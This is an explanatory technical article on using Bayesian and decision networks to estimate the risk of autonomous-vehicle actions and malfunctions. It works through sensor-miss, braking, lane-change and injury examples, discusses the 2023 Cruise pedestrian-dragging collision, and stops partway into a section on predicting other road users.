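# Bayesian networks for predicting the consequences of an autonomous vehicle's actions and malfunctions

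## Risk, Bayesian networks and a small worked example

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that can drive itself, without a human driver, in the conditions it was designed for. Its computer has to choose between actions such as braking, holding its speed or changing lane on incomplete information, because sensors miss pedestrians, other road users behave unexpectedly, and components fail. Engineers build risk models to estimate numerically what will probably happen if the vehicle takes an action or a part stops working, and how bad the result would be.

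A Bayesian network is one form such a model can take. It is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the method in 1985, and engineers used it to diagnose patients and broken machines well before anyone applied it to driving. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) tabulated thirteen applications to unmanned cars, aircraft, ships and spacecraft. Its "risk assessment" category included predicting the consequences of a vehicle's actions or malfunctions. The field was young, and experts had drawn most of the networks by hand. Almost all the results came from simulation. In one of the few studies on cars, Li and colleagues simulated a 100-second drive through a city and blocked the satellite navigation signal from second 20 to second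 60, which raised the estimated risk.

### Risk as expected loss

*Risk* has a technical meaning in vehicle safety. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which compares the vocabulary of automated-driving regulation, quotes the standard definition: the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. "Combination" could mean several things. The usual choice is to multiply and add. List the possible outcomes, give each one a probability p and a loss ℓ (a number for how bad it is, in money, injuries or an arbitrary scale), and then

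risk = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + … + pₙℓₙ

Suppose a vehicle approaching a crossing has a 0.001 chance of a minor collision with a loss of 20, and a 0.00001 chance of a severe one with a loss of 5,000. The minor collision contributes 0.02 to the risk and the severe one 0.05, for a total of 0.07. Most of the risk comes from the severe collision, even though it is a hundred times less likely. The units of risk depend on the units of probability and loss. In an example from TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a yearly probability and a loss in euros give a risk in euros per year. For a vehicle, a rate per kilometre or per manoeuvre is often more useful.

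Where positions and speeds vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define the risk at a given moment as the expected severity of a collision. They integrate a severity function, which depends on the two vehicles' speeds and relative heading, over all the uncertain positions, headings and speeds at which the vehicles would touch. If severity is constant, the risk is the probability of a collision times that constant.

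The same idea appears in ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise when a driving function works as built but can't handle some traffic situations. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), an annex to the standard has developers accept a system if E[H] < A_H with a stated confidence, where E[H] is the expected harm per distance or time and A_H is the acceptance limit. The annex's example counts collisions per distance after late or missed detections, which in effect gives every collision a loss of 1. Developers can also split the expected rate of hazardous behaviour into the rate of a triggering event and the probability that the trigger leads to the behaviour, which gives a causal model with one link. For example, if an emergency braking system wrongly predicts a collision twice per 1,000 km and brakes on one in ten of those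 predictions, it brakes unnecessarily 0.2 times per 1,000 km.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the full list of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They called "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A single number does hide that difference, but a vehicle choosing between braking and swerving needs some way to rank those actions, which the list alone doesn't provide. A model that gives the probability of each outcome lets engineers inspect the list before combining it into a single number. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, without which the number covers only the accidents that the modeller imagined.

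### What a Bayesian network is

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram and a set of probabilities. Each node in the diagram is a variable, such as whether it is raining or whether the camera has missed a pedestrian. Arrows run from some nodes to others and never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its *parents*. Each variable has a *conditional probability table*, which lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A variable without parents has one set of probabilities.

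Together the tables fix the joint distribution, meaning the probability of every complete combination of values. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, gives the rule:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = the product, over all i, of P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The textbook chapter *Belief Networks* derives this in two steps. It first puts the variables in some order and uses the chain rule of probability, which always holds, to write the joint distribution as the product of each variable's probability given *all* the variables before it. Then, for each variable, it keeps only the predecessors on which that variable directly depends, and these form its parent set.

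Dropping a predecessor means claiming *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if you can learn nothing more about one from the other once you know the third. In Pearl's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Season and slipperiness are related, but if you already know that the pavement is wet, knowing that it is winter does not change the probability that it is slippery, so the diagram needs no arrow from season to slipperiness.

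These omissions make the method practical by reducing the number of probabilities it needs. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries, while a network of the same variables needs at most 80 if none has more than three parents.

### Rain, camera and lidar

Take three yes-or-no variables: rain, a camera miss and a lidar miss. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) A pedestrian is in front of the vehicle, and a "miss" means that the sensor's software fails to detect that person. Arrows run from rain to each kind of miss. The numbers are round ones for easy arithmetic:

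- Rain has probability 0.1.
- In rain, the camera misses with probability 0.1, and so does the lidar.
- In dry weather, each misses with probability 0.01.

There is no arrow between the two sensors. Once the weather is known, a camera miss says nothing about whether the lidar will miss as well. The joint distribution is therefore P(rain) × P(camera | rain) × P(lidar | rain), which gives eight combinations:

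| Weather | Camera | Lidar | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | misses | misses | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00100 |
| Rain | misses | detects | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.00900 |
| Rain | detects | misses | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.00900 |
| Rain | detects | detects | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.08100 |
| Dry | misses | misses | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00009 |
| Dry | misses | detects | 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00891 |
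| Dry | detects | misses | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 | 0.00891 |
| Dry | detects | detects | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.88209 |

Any question about the three variables is now a matter of adding rows. Both sensors miss in two of them, so

P(both miss) = 0.00100 + 0.00009 = 0.00109

or about once in 900 encounters. The same table also works backwards, from effect to cause. If both sensors have missed, the probability that it is raining is the rainy share of that total:

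P(rain | both missed) = 0.00100 / 0.00109 ≈ 0.92

The initial probability of rain was 0.1, and two misses have made rain nearly certain. A camera miss alone raises the probability only to 0.53, because the camera misses with overall probability 0.019, of which 0.010 comes from rainy encounters. If we then learn that the lidar detected the pedestrian, the probability of rain falls to 0.50.

In the example, camera and lidar misses are conditionally independent given the weather, but they are not independent. In rain, the probability of a lidar miss is 0.1 whether or not the camera also misses. When the weather is unknown, a camera miss makes rain more likely, which raises the probability of a lidar miss from 0.019 to 0.057. Leaving out the rain node would lose this connection and make a double miss look rarer than it is.

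How realistic is the structure? The arrow from rain to lidar has measurements behind it. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) reports tests of lidar and radar in rain and fog, and traces the losses to a weakened signal, droplets on the sensor and changes in how well the target reflects. The missing arrow between the sensors is harder to defend. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians, the lidar detector 50.8%, and both together 37.1%, where independence would give 29.4%. (The rates are so high because they count every labelled pedestrian in every frame, however distant or hidden.)

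Distance is an obvious common parent, since far objects are hard for both detectors, but it does not explain all the shared misses. Among objects of all kinds within 10 m, the camera detector missed 18.7% and the lidar detector 15.6%. If distance band were the only common cause, both detectors would miss 2.9% of these objects, but both missed 5.2%. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather, so their data cannot confirm or refute the rain node, but they do show that leaving out an arrow makes a factual claim that can be checked.

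### Competing causes

Two effects of a common cause are linked until you know the cause, whereas two unrelated causes of a common effect become linked once you observe the effect. *Belief Networks* gives the example of a fire alarm that either a fire or tampering can set off. The probability of tampering starts at 0.02, and a report that people are leaving the building raises it to 0.399. When someone then sees smoke, fire becomes the likely explanation, with a probability of 0.964, and the probability of tampering falls to 0.0284 even though nobody has inspected the alarm.

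This is called *explaining away*, and fault diagnosis relies on it. If the rain example includes a dirty lens as a second cause of camera misses, a miss makes both dirt and rain more probable. A wet windscreen then makes dirt less probable again.

### Observing and intervening

Every question so far has been about what to expect after *seeing* something, but questions about actions and failures are different. If a technician unplugs the camera, the camera will certainly miss the pedestrian, but that miss is no reason to think it is raining.

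Pearl's notation for setting a variable to a value from outside is do(x), an *intervention*. To calculate its effect, delete the arrows into that variable, fix its value, and leave all the other tables alone. In the example the arrow from rain to camera disappears, and what is left is P(rain) × P(lidar | rain). The two kinds of question then give different answers:

| | Probability of rain | Probability that the lidar misses |
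|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about the camera | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| Camera observed to miss | 0.53 | 0.057 |
| Camera unplugged: do(camera misses) | 0.10 | 0.019 |

The bottom row applies when an engineer wants to know how dangerous a dead camera is. An engineer who instead looks up what happened in the past when the camera missed someone will be using the middle row.

The probabilities alone do not determine which way the arrows point. Pearl cites a theorem he proved with Thomas Verma that data cannot distinguish two networks if they join the same pairs of variables and if arrows from two unjoined variables meet at the same places in both. A network with arrows from camera miss to rain and from rain to lidar miss meets both conditions, and with suitable tables it reproduces all eight probabilities above exactly. But it also implies that unplugging the camera raises the chance of rain to 0.53.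 Someone has to rule it out using knowledge of how weather and cameras work.

### Adding time and decisions

A *dynamic Bayesian network* repeats the same network at successive moments, with arrows from one moment to the next. Rain now depends on rain a second ago, and a pedestrian's position depends on the previous position and speed. An arrow from a miss in one camera frame to a miss in the next can account for a pedestrian who stays hidden behind a parked van. Usually each moment depends only on the one before it, so the same set of tables can be used for the whole sequence.

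A *decision network*, also called an influence diagram, adds nodes for the available actions and for the loss from each outcome. The lecture slides *Making Decisions Under Uncertainty* define the simplest version as having decision nodes, ordinary random nodes, and one utility node with no arrows out of it, whose value depends on its parents. For an AV, the decision might be "brake" or "hold speed", and the utility would be the negative of the loss. The computer calculates the expected loss for each action and takes the action with the lowest. Choosing an action is an intervention, so the arrows used to predict its effects have to be causal.

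### Comparison with a learned crash predictor

Instead of drawing a Bayesian network, a developer can train a single model, typically a neural network, to predict the probability of a crash directly from a description of the traffic scene. The developer then doesn't have to name the causes or sort speeds and distances into categories. For ranking scenes by risk, a hand-drawn Bayesian network would probably add little if the scenes resemble the training data.

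The case for a Bayesian network is stronger when the question is what happens after a part fails. Pearl describes Bayesian networks as models of the environment and neural networks as models of the reasoning process. Each table in a Bayesian network represents one mechanism, so an engineer can represent a disabled part by changing the diagram locally, without retraining. A learned predictor whose training data included no lidar failures offers no comparable guarantee. This advantage depends on the other mechanisms staying the same. If the vehicle's software slows down the car whenever the lidar fails, the diagram needs an arrow from lidar failure to speed, or its predictions will be wrong.

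Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, assessed Bayesian networks as a way to model the risks that advanced AI systems pose to society, but their assessment also applies to autonomous vehicles. They say the networks make causal structure explicit, so that a later step can depend on an earlier one, and let analysts update estimates as new evidence comes in. The drawbacks they list are the amount of computation, the number of probabilities to specify, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated probabilities from experts.

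Those requirements are easy to underestimate from a three-node network, which needs only five numbers. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents has 1,024 rows in its table, and finer categories add more. *Belief Networks* notes that data and experts can seldom supply so many probabilities. Exact updating in an arbitrary network is also NP-hard, so in practice the calculation time can grow exponentially with the size of the most tightly connected group of variables. Pearl recommends approximating by random simulation when exact updating takes too long.

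Recent projects divide the work between people and data differently. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), the arrows come partly from fault trees, which are diagrams that work back from an accident to the combinations of failures behind it, and experts typically fill in the first tables. *CRRL* (2026), a system for helping autonomous vehicles recover from trouble, has a network for encounters between two cars. Its developers used expert knowledge to choose the arrows, such as those from speed and steering to collision, and estimated the tables from driving logs. More logs would make those estimates more precise but would not add an arrow the experts had left out.

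## Calculating the expected harm of a driving decision

A decision network picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In symbols,

expected loss of action a = sum over outcomes y of P(y | do(a), e) × L(a, y)

where e stands for everything the sensors have reported so far, and L(a, y) for the loss if action a leads to outcome y.

### A braking decision, step by step

Suppose the camera picks up something ahead that may be a pedestrian, and the network puts the probability of a real pedestrian at 0.02. The vehicle can hold its speed or brake hard. These numbers are invented:

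- If someone is there, holding speed leads to a collision with probability 0.5, and braking with probability 0.05.
- A following car runs into the back of the vehicle with probability 0.0001 if it holds speed and 0.004 if it brakes.
- Hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 5,000, a rear-end collision 200, and the jolt and delay of braking 0.5.

| | Hold speed | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian | 0.02 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 50 | 0.02 × 0.05 × 5,000 = 5 |
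| Hit from behind | 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02 | 0.004 × 200 = 0.8 |
| Jolt and delay | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss | 50.02 | 6.3 |

Braking has a much lower expected loss than holding speed, even though 98 times out of 100 nobody is there. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, the expected loss is 2,500p + 0.02 for holding speed and 250p + 1.3 for braking. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.0006, and braking is better above that threshold. A vehicle with such a low threshold would brake for a lot of shadows and plastic bags. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a better camera or has to argue that one of the losses is wrong.

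The calculation ranks only the actions it is given. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (Damerow, Puphal and colleagues, 2023) compares three actions for a car approaching an intersection where buildings hide the crossing traffic: keeping the same speed, braking to stop at the line, and accelerating to pass in front of a hidden car. Steering is not included. In one replay of a recorded drive, the car was 16 m from the line and travelling at 14 m/s. Accelerating would have required 3 m/s², compared with 5 m/s² for stopping, but the system rejected it because the car would have had to reach 17 m/s, which is over the 50 km/h limit.

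### Google's lane-change table

A patent granted to Google has a fuller example. In Teller and Lombrozo (2014), *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, an AV has stopped in the right-hand lane behind a large truck that partly hides the traffic light. It could move into the left-hand lane for a better view. The inventors list what might go wrong, give each event a "risk magnitude" (a loss), and multiply by its probability:

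| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the AV | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the AV | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle coming up in the left lane hits the AV | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The AV hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
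| **Risk cost, no right turn planned** | | | **8** |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| **Risk cost, right turn planned** | | | **58** |

Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. The AV would read the light correctly with probability 0.6 from behind the truck and 0.9 from the left lane, so changing lanes gains 0.3 × 100 = 30 points. Subtracting the 8 points of risk gives a score of 22, which is above the threshold of 10, so the AV changes lanes. If the AV plans to turn right, the risk is 58 points and the score is 30 − 58 = −28, so it stays behind the truck.

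Teller and Lombrozo call the details illustrative and report no data to support them. The table is a plain expected-cost sum that doesn't use a Bayesian network. The patent mentions Bayesian networks only as one possible way to combine sensor readings. A network would fill in the probability column, so that rain, for instance, could raise the probabilities in several rows at once.

The decision depends on p, the probability of hitting a pedestrian. The other rows add up to 7, so the score is 23 − 100,000p. It falls to 10, where the decision flips, when p is 0.013%, thirteen times the assumed value of 0.001%. A developer would need records of a great many lane changes to tell these probabilities apart, since they correspond to hitting one pedestrian in 7,700 lane changes and one in 100,000.

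Another passage of the patent uses much larger hypothetical probabilities of hitting a pedestrian, 0.1% in the lane nearest the curb and 0.07% in the lane nearest the middle. With 0.07% in the table, the pedestrian penalty becomes 70 and the score drops to −47, so the AV does not change lanes. It stays in the curb lane even though it is more likely to hit a pedestrian there, with a penalty of 100.

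The mistake is to treat doing nothing as free. Teller and Lombrozo do allow for a relative version, in which the risk cost is the difference between the new position and the current one, and that version is the right one for choosing between actions. (One passage of the patent gets the sign backwards: it subtracts the new risk from the current risk, which would make a safer position count as a cost.)

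### A network that chooses routes and times

Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, did use a Bayesian network to supply the probabilities. Its inputs are the number of pedestrians around the vehicle, whether it is night, the day of the week and the weather, and its output is the probability of an accident. For each second i of a journey, the risk is

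Rᵢ = Qᵢ × $10,000,000 × P(accident | inputs at second i)

where Qᵢ is the number of pedestrians within 20 m. With five pedestrians nearby and an accident probability of one in a million, that second adds $50. The risk of the journey is the sum over all its seconds, a total that depends on the length of the time step unless the probabilities are rescaled to match.

They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three routes between two points, seven departure times and seven days of the week, for 147 options in total. They chose where to place crowds, such as around offices at 9:00 and 17:00 on weekdays and around shopping malls in the evening. After simulating each option a hundred times, they checked whether the average risk on other days and at other times could be used to predict the lowest-risk choice. The prediction was correct for the route in 98% of cases, the day in 88% and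 the departure time in 72%. Random guessing would be correct in 33%, 14% and 14%. A separately trained controller drove the car and hit no pedestrians.

These percentages measure how often the procedure chose the "right" option, meaning the one with the lowest risk according to the same network and the same assumed crowds. A score of 98% therefore means that the simulated crowds followed a regular pattern. Mokhtari and Wagner attribute the score to one route usually avoiding the pedestrians. When they had earlier applied the procedure to recorded pedestrian data, it picked the right departure time only 19% of the time, which they put down to the narrower range of hours in those data. The simulation could not test the accident probabilities, because the controller never hit anyone on either the supposedly dangerous journeys or the safe ones.

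Mokhtari and Wagner state openly that they chose the network's probabilities arbitrarily, for lack of published data on AV accidents. They argue that this doesn't affect the vehicle's decisions, because it compares all its options under the same assumptions. For the $10 million they are right, since doubling it doubles the risk of every option and leaves the ranking alone. For the probabilities the argument fails. Take two routes:

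- Route A spends 10 seconds near ten pedestrians.
- Route B spends 60 seconds near two pedestrians.

If the accident probability per second is one in a million near ten people and 0.5 in a million near two, route A has a risk of $1,000 and route B has a risk of $600. The simulation gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.9 for the second figure, but at 0.9 in a million B's risk rises to $1,080 and A becomes the better route.

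The loss formula has a similar problem. It adds $10 million for every pedestrian within 20 m, as if any accident killed all of them. If a car strikes only one person, who has a 10% chance of dying, the expected loss from deaths is $1 million, however many others are nearby. With one pedestrian nearby, the formula gives $10 million, ten times too much, and with ten nearby it gives $100 million, a hundred times too much. Because the error grows with the number of pedestrians, it doesn't cancel when the vehicle compares routes, and the vehicle avoids busy streets more strongly than the danger there warrants.

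The formula also leaves out speed. It assigns the same loss to a car passing through a crowded market at 10 km/h as at 50 km/h, so it doesn't account for slower impacts being less severe.

### From impact speed to injury

An injury-risk curve gives the probability of an injury of a given severity as a function of how violent the impact is. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses one inside a motion planner. It defines harm H as the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, meaning that the person's worst injury scores at least 3, "serious", on the standard medical scale.

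The first step finds Δv, the change in speed that the crash forces on road user A when it meets road user B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction shares it out so that the lighter party takes more of the change. The second step turns Δv into a probability:

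H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ set the position and steepness of the curve, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted them to a US government sample of crash reports, separately for protected road users, such as car occupants, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

Take a 1,500 kg car and a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. At 50 km/h the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 50 = 47.6 km/h, and the car's by only 2.4 km/h. To get a probability, use made-up constants of c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h and c_area = 0:

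| Impact speed | Pedestrian's Δv | H |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 19.0 km/h | 0.04 |
| 30 km/h | 28.6 km/h | 0.11 |
| 40 km/h | 38.1 km/h | 0.23 |
| 50 km/h | 47.6 km/h | 0.44 |

With these constants, an impact at 50 km/h is about four times as likely to cause serious injury as one at 30 km/h. In the example above, braking cut the probability of hitting the pedestrian by a factor of ten. If braking also reduces the impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h in the cases where the car still hits the pedestrian, the expected injury falls by a factor of about 42.

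Damerow and colleagues measure damage differently, by the energy that a collision transfers. For two road users approaching each other at speed v, it is

½ × m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

times a weighting factor. They wrote this for collisions between cars, and it would go badly wrong if someone carried it over to pedestrians with the same weight. At any given speed, a collision between two 1,500 kg cars transfers about ten times as much energy as one between such a car and a 75 kg pedestrian, yet the pedestrian is in far more danger than the people in the cars. Fitting separate curves for protected and unprotected road users avoids this.

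Injury curves based on police reports can overstate the danger of low speeds, because the reports miss many low-speed collisions in which nobody was hurt. A more serious problem for pedestrians is that Δv describes only the first impact, and leaves out what happens when the person hits the road or goes under a wheel.

### Whose harm counts, and in what units

Mokhtari and Wagner express loss in dollars to put injuries and property damage on one scale, which they describe as standard practice in risk management. They add that manufacturers could set their own values. Geisslinger and colleagues object to much of this and leave property out of their harm scale, along with the victim's age, gender and quality of life. They also decline to decide whether death is worse than an injury that disables someone for life.

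Not deciding how to weigh a death against a serious injury from which someone recovers means that they count the same, because H is the probability of a serious injury or worse. The planner also trades safety against convenience. As long as it can find a path within its risk limit, it adds a penalty for risk to the penalties for discomfort and slow progress, so the weights on those terms determine how much delay it accepts for a given reduction in risk.

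Google's point system contains a similar exchange rate. The penalty is 100,000 points for hitting a pedestrian and 50 for disrupting a planned right turn, so hitting one pedestrian counts the same as disrupting 2,000 turns. If each disruption delays the car by two minutes, that is about 67 hours of delay. Hardly anyone would defend the rate when it is stated that way. The best argument for measuring harm in money is that it makes such rates explicit. A figure of $10 million per death means spending up to $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and people can debate whether that is enough and where the figure came from. Mokhtari and Wagner took theirs from the insurance cover recommended for company vehicles, which reflects what the owner might have to pay more than what the victim loses.

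Even if everyone agreed on the units, adding up the harm ignores who bears it. Suppose an AV can pass a cyclist closely, which puts a risk of 8 on the cyclist and none on its passenger, or swing out towards oncoming traffic, which puts a risk of 5 on each of them. The average risk is 4 for the close pass and 5 for the wide one, so a planner that minimises the average will choose the close pass.

Geisslinger and colleagues think this is unfair to vulnerable road users, and they add an equality term, the average difference in risk between people. This difference is 8 for the close pass and 0 for the wide one, so the planner chooses the wide pass if the weight on equality is more than an eighth of the weight on the average. A planner that used only the equality term would choose a risk of 9 for each person over risks of 8 and 0, even though both people would be worse off. Another term penalises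 the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. Used alone, it would make the planner accept a likely moderate injury to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a severe one.

The most contentious term concerns responsibility. If a road user creates the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, the planner gives that person's risk less weight in the average. Geisslinger and colleagues defend this as fair to people who follow the rules and as a deterrent to pedestrians who might step out because they expect an AV to always stop. The obvious objection is that people also break traffic rules by mistake, and that a child who runs into the road has done nothing to deserve a car that brakes later. The discount never reaches 100% and does not apply to the terms for equality and worst harm, which partly answers the objection. But the strength of the objection depends largely on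 the size of the discount for each kind of violation, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to future research.

Finally, Geisslinger and colleagues cap the risk of any path the planner may choose, as long as a path below the cap exists. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap, the AV stays behind. The cap limits the risk the planner can impose to shorten a journey, and Geisslinger and colleagues want society to debate what the cap should be.

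### Why crash records mislead about braking

The expected-loss formula treats braking as an intervention, whereas crash records only show what happened to drivers who braked. Hard braking is associated with more harm in those records, because drivers brake hard when a crash is already likely, even though it usually reduces the harm.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 recorded encounters, 1,000 were emergencies. In the emergencies, 900 drivers braked hard and 180 of them crashed, while 100 did not brake and 90 of them crashed. Nobody crashed in the other 99,000 encounters, in which 990 drivers braked hard unnecessarily. Altogether, 180 of the 1,890 drivers who braked hard crashed (9.5%), compared with 90 of the 98,110 who didn't (0.09%).

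| | Brake hard | Don't brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate observed in the records | 9.5% | 0.09% |
| Crash rate if every driver did this | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Going by the top row, hard braking looks about a hundred times as dangerous as not braking, because drivers brake hard when they are already in trouble. The bottom row comes from treating emergencies and ordinary encounters separately and then combining them in their true proportions:

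P(crash | do(brake)) = P(emergency) × P(crash | brake, emergency) + P(no emergency) × P(crash | brake, no emergency)

or 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.002. The same sum without braking gives 0.009. A vehicle that has detected an emergency would compare 0.2 with 0.9 directly.

This correction works only if the records show which encounters were emergencies. A yes-or-no entry may be too coarse, since drivers probably brake hardest when they have the least time left. An AV's logs are better in one respect, because a developer can store every input that led the software to brake. But if the software always brakes in a given situation, the logs contain no examples of what happens there when it doesn't. For those cases the developer has to use physics or simulation.

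### Stop or pull over: the Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 35 km/h and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and then dragged her along the road. She had been crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, so a responsibility discount like the one above might well have applied to her. Cruise later released the investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

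The braking record fits the pattern of the previous example. The car's sensors logged a peak deceleration of 1.17 g, so a database would list this event under both "hard braking" and "collision". But the software sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent calculated from the car's speed and stopping distance that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if the software had sent the command 0.78 seconds before contact.

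That was just when she landed in the lane, so the car would have had to react instantly, and Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more weight on whether the car could physically have stopped, and on the warning it already had from tracking her as she stood in the other vehicle's path. Both accept that braking somewhat later could still have made the impact less severe.

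The car hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. About 0.05 seconds later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. A curve based on Δv would predict almost no harm from a movement that slow.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car moved after the collision because its software misclassified the impact. The software chose between stopping and pulling over based on features of the collision, such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop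 after a frontal one.

Neither document describes an expected-loss calculation, but setting one up helps to locate the error. The losses here are invented:

| | Person is clear of the car | Person is under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped in the lane | 2 | 2 |
| Pull over | 0.5 | 500 |

Staying put has an expected loss of 2 whether or not the person is under the car, because another vehicle might hit the stationary car. If u is the probability that the person is under the car, pulling over has an expected loss of 0.5 + 499.5u, so the two actions are equal at u ≈ 0.003. Software that treats the side impact as certain sets u to zero and calculates that pulling over has a quarter of the expected loss of staying put. If it assigned even a 1% probability to the person being underneath, the expected loss of pulling over would be 5.5, and the car should stay where it is.

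Pulling over also lacked its supposed benefit, because the car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to take it. The software rejected that spot because a lane edge was mislabelled in the car's map. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

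*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for a remote operator to confirm that moving is safe, an action the table leaves out. If waiting adds a loss of 0.3, u is 0.01, and the operator can always see where the person is, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.8, which is lower than for either staying put for good or pulling over at once. It is still only 1.3 if the operator overlooks a trapped person one time in ten. This calculation derives the value of looking from the losses and probabilities, whereas Google's patent assigned the traffic light 100 points by hand. Cruise's remote operators connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

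The car also collected evidence during the manoeuvre. The woman's body held it back, and the traction control recorded wheel slip 3.8 seconds after contact. Suppose the software had started with u = 0.001, low enough to justify pulling over in the table above, and that slip has a probability of 0.5 with a person underneath and 0.001 otherwise. The updated probability is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.000999) ≈ 0.33, a hundred times the level at which the car should stop. The real software never identified the person. It stopped the car 8.8 seconds after contact only because it attributed the mismatch in wheel speeds to a vehicle fault.

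Cruise estimated that collisions with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and five a year. Cruise remedied the defect with a software update that would have kept the car where it was on 2 October. The recall report contains no estimate of how many more cars the update would leave stopped in traffic, or of the harm they might cause.

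## Predicting what other road users will do in the next few seconds

The expected loss of braking or pulling out depends partly on what other people will do, for instance on whether a driver on a side road is about to give way. No sensor measures that directly, so an AV has to infer it from noisy measurements of positions and speeds, and then work out how likely a collision is.

A dynamic Bayesian network for this task can represent each moment with four layers:

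- **Intention:** what the driver wants to do, such as give way or turn left.
- **Manoeuvre:** what the driver is doing about it now, such as braking or holding speed.
- **Physical state:** the car's true position, heading and speed.
- **Measurement:** what the radar, lidar or camera reports.

An arrow runs from each layer in the list to the next, because intentions shape manoeuvres, manoeuvres change the physical state, and the physical state produces the measurements. Further arrows run from each of the first three layers to the same layer a moment later. The vehicle observes only the measurements. Designers typically merge intention and manoeuvre into one layer, leaving three. Other divisions exist, and the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with the driver's route at the top, the manoeuvre below it and continuous actions at the bottom.

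### Predict and update

Write xₜ for all the hidden variables at moment t, and zₜ for the measurements. The computer alternates between two steps. The *predict* step moves the previous estimate forward in time:

P(xₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) = sum over xₜ₋₁ of P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ₋₁ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

The *update* step multiplies the result by how well each possibility explains the new measurement:

P(xₜ | z₁, …, zₜ) = P(zₜ | xₜ) × P(xₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) / P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

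The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas assume that the next state depends only on the present one.

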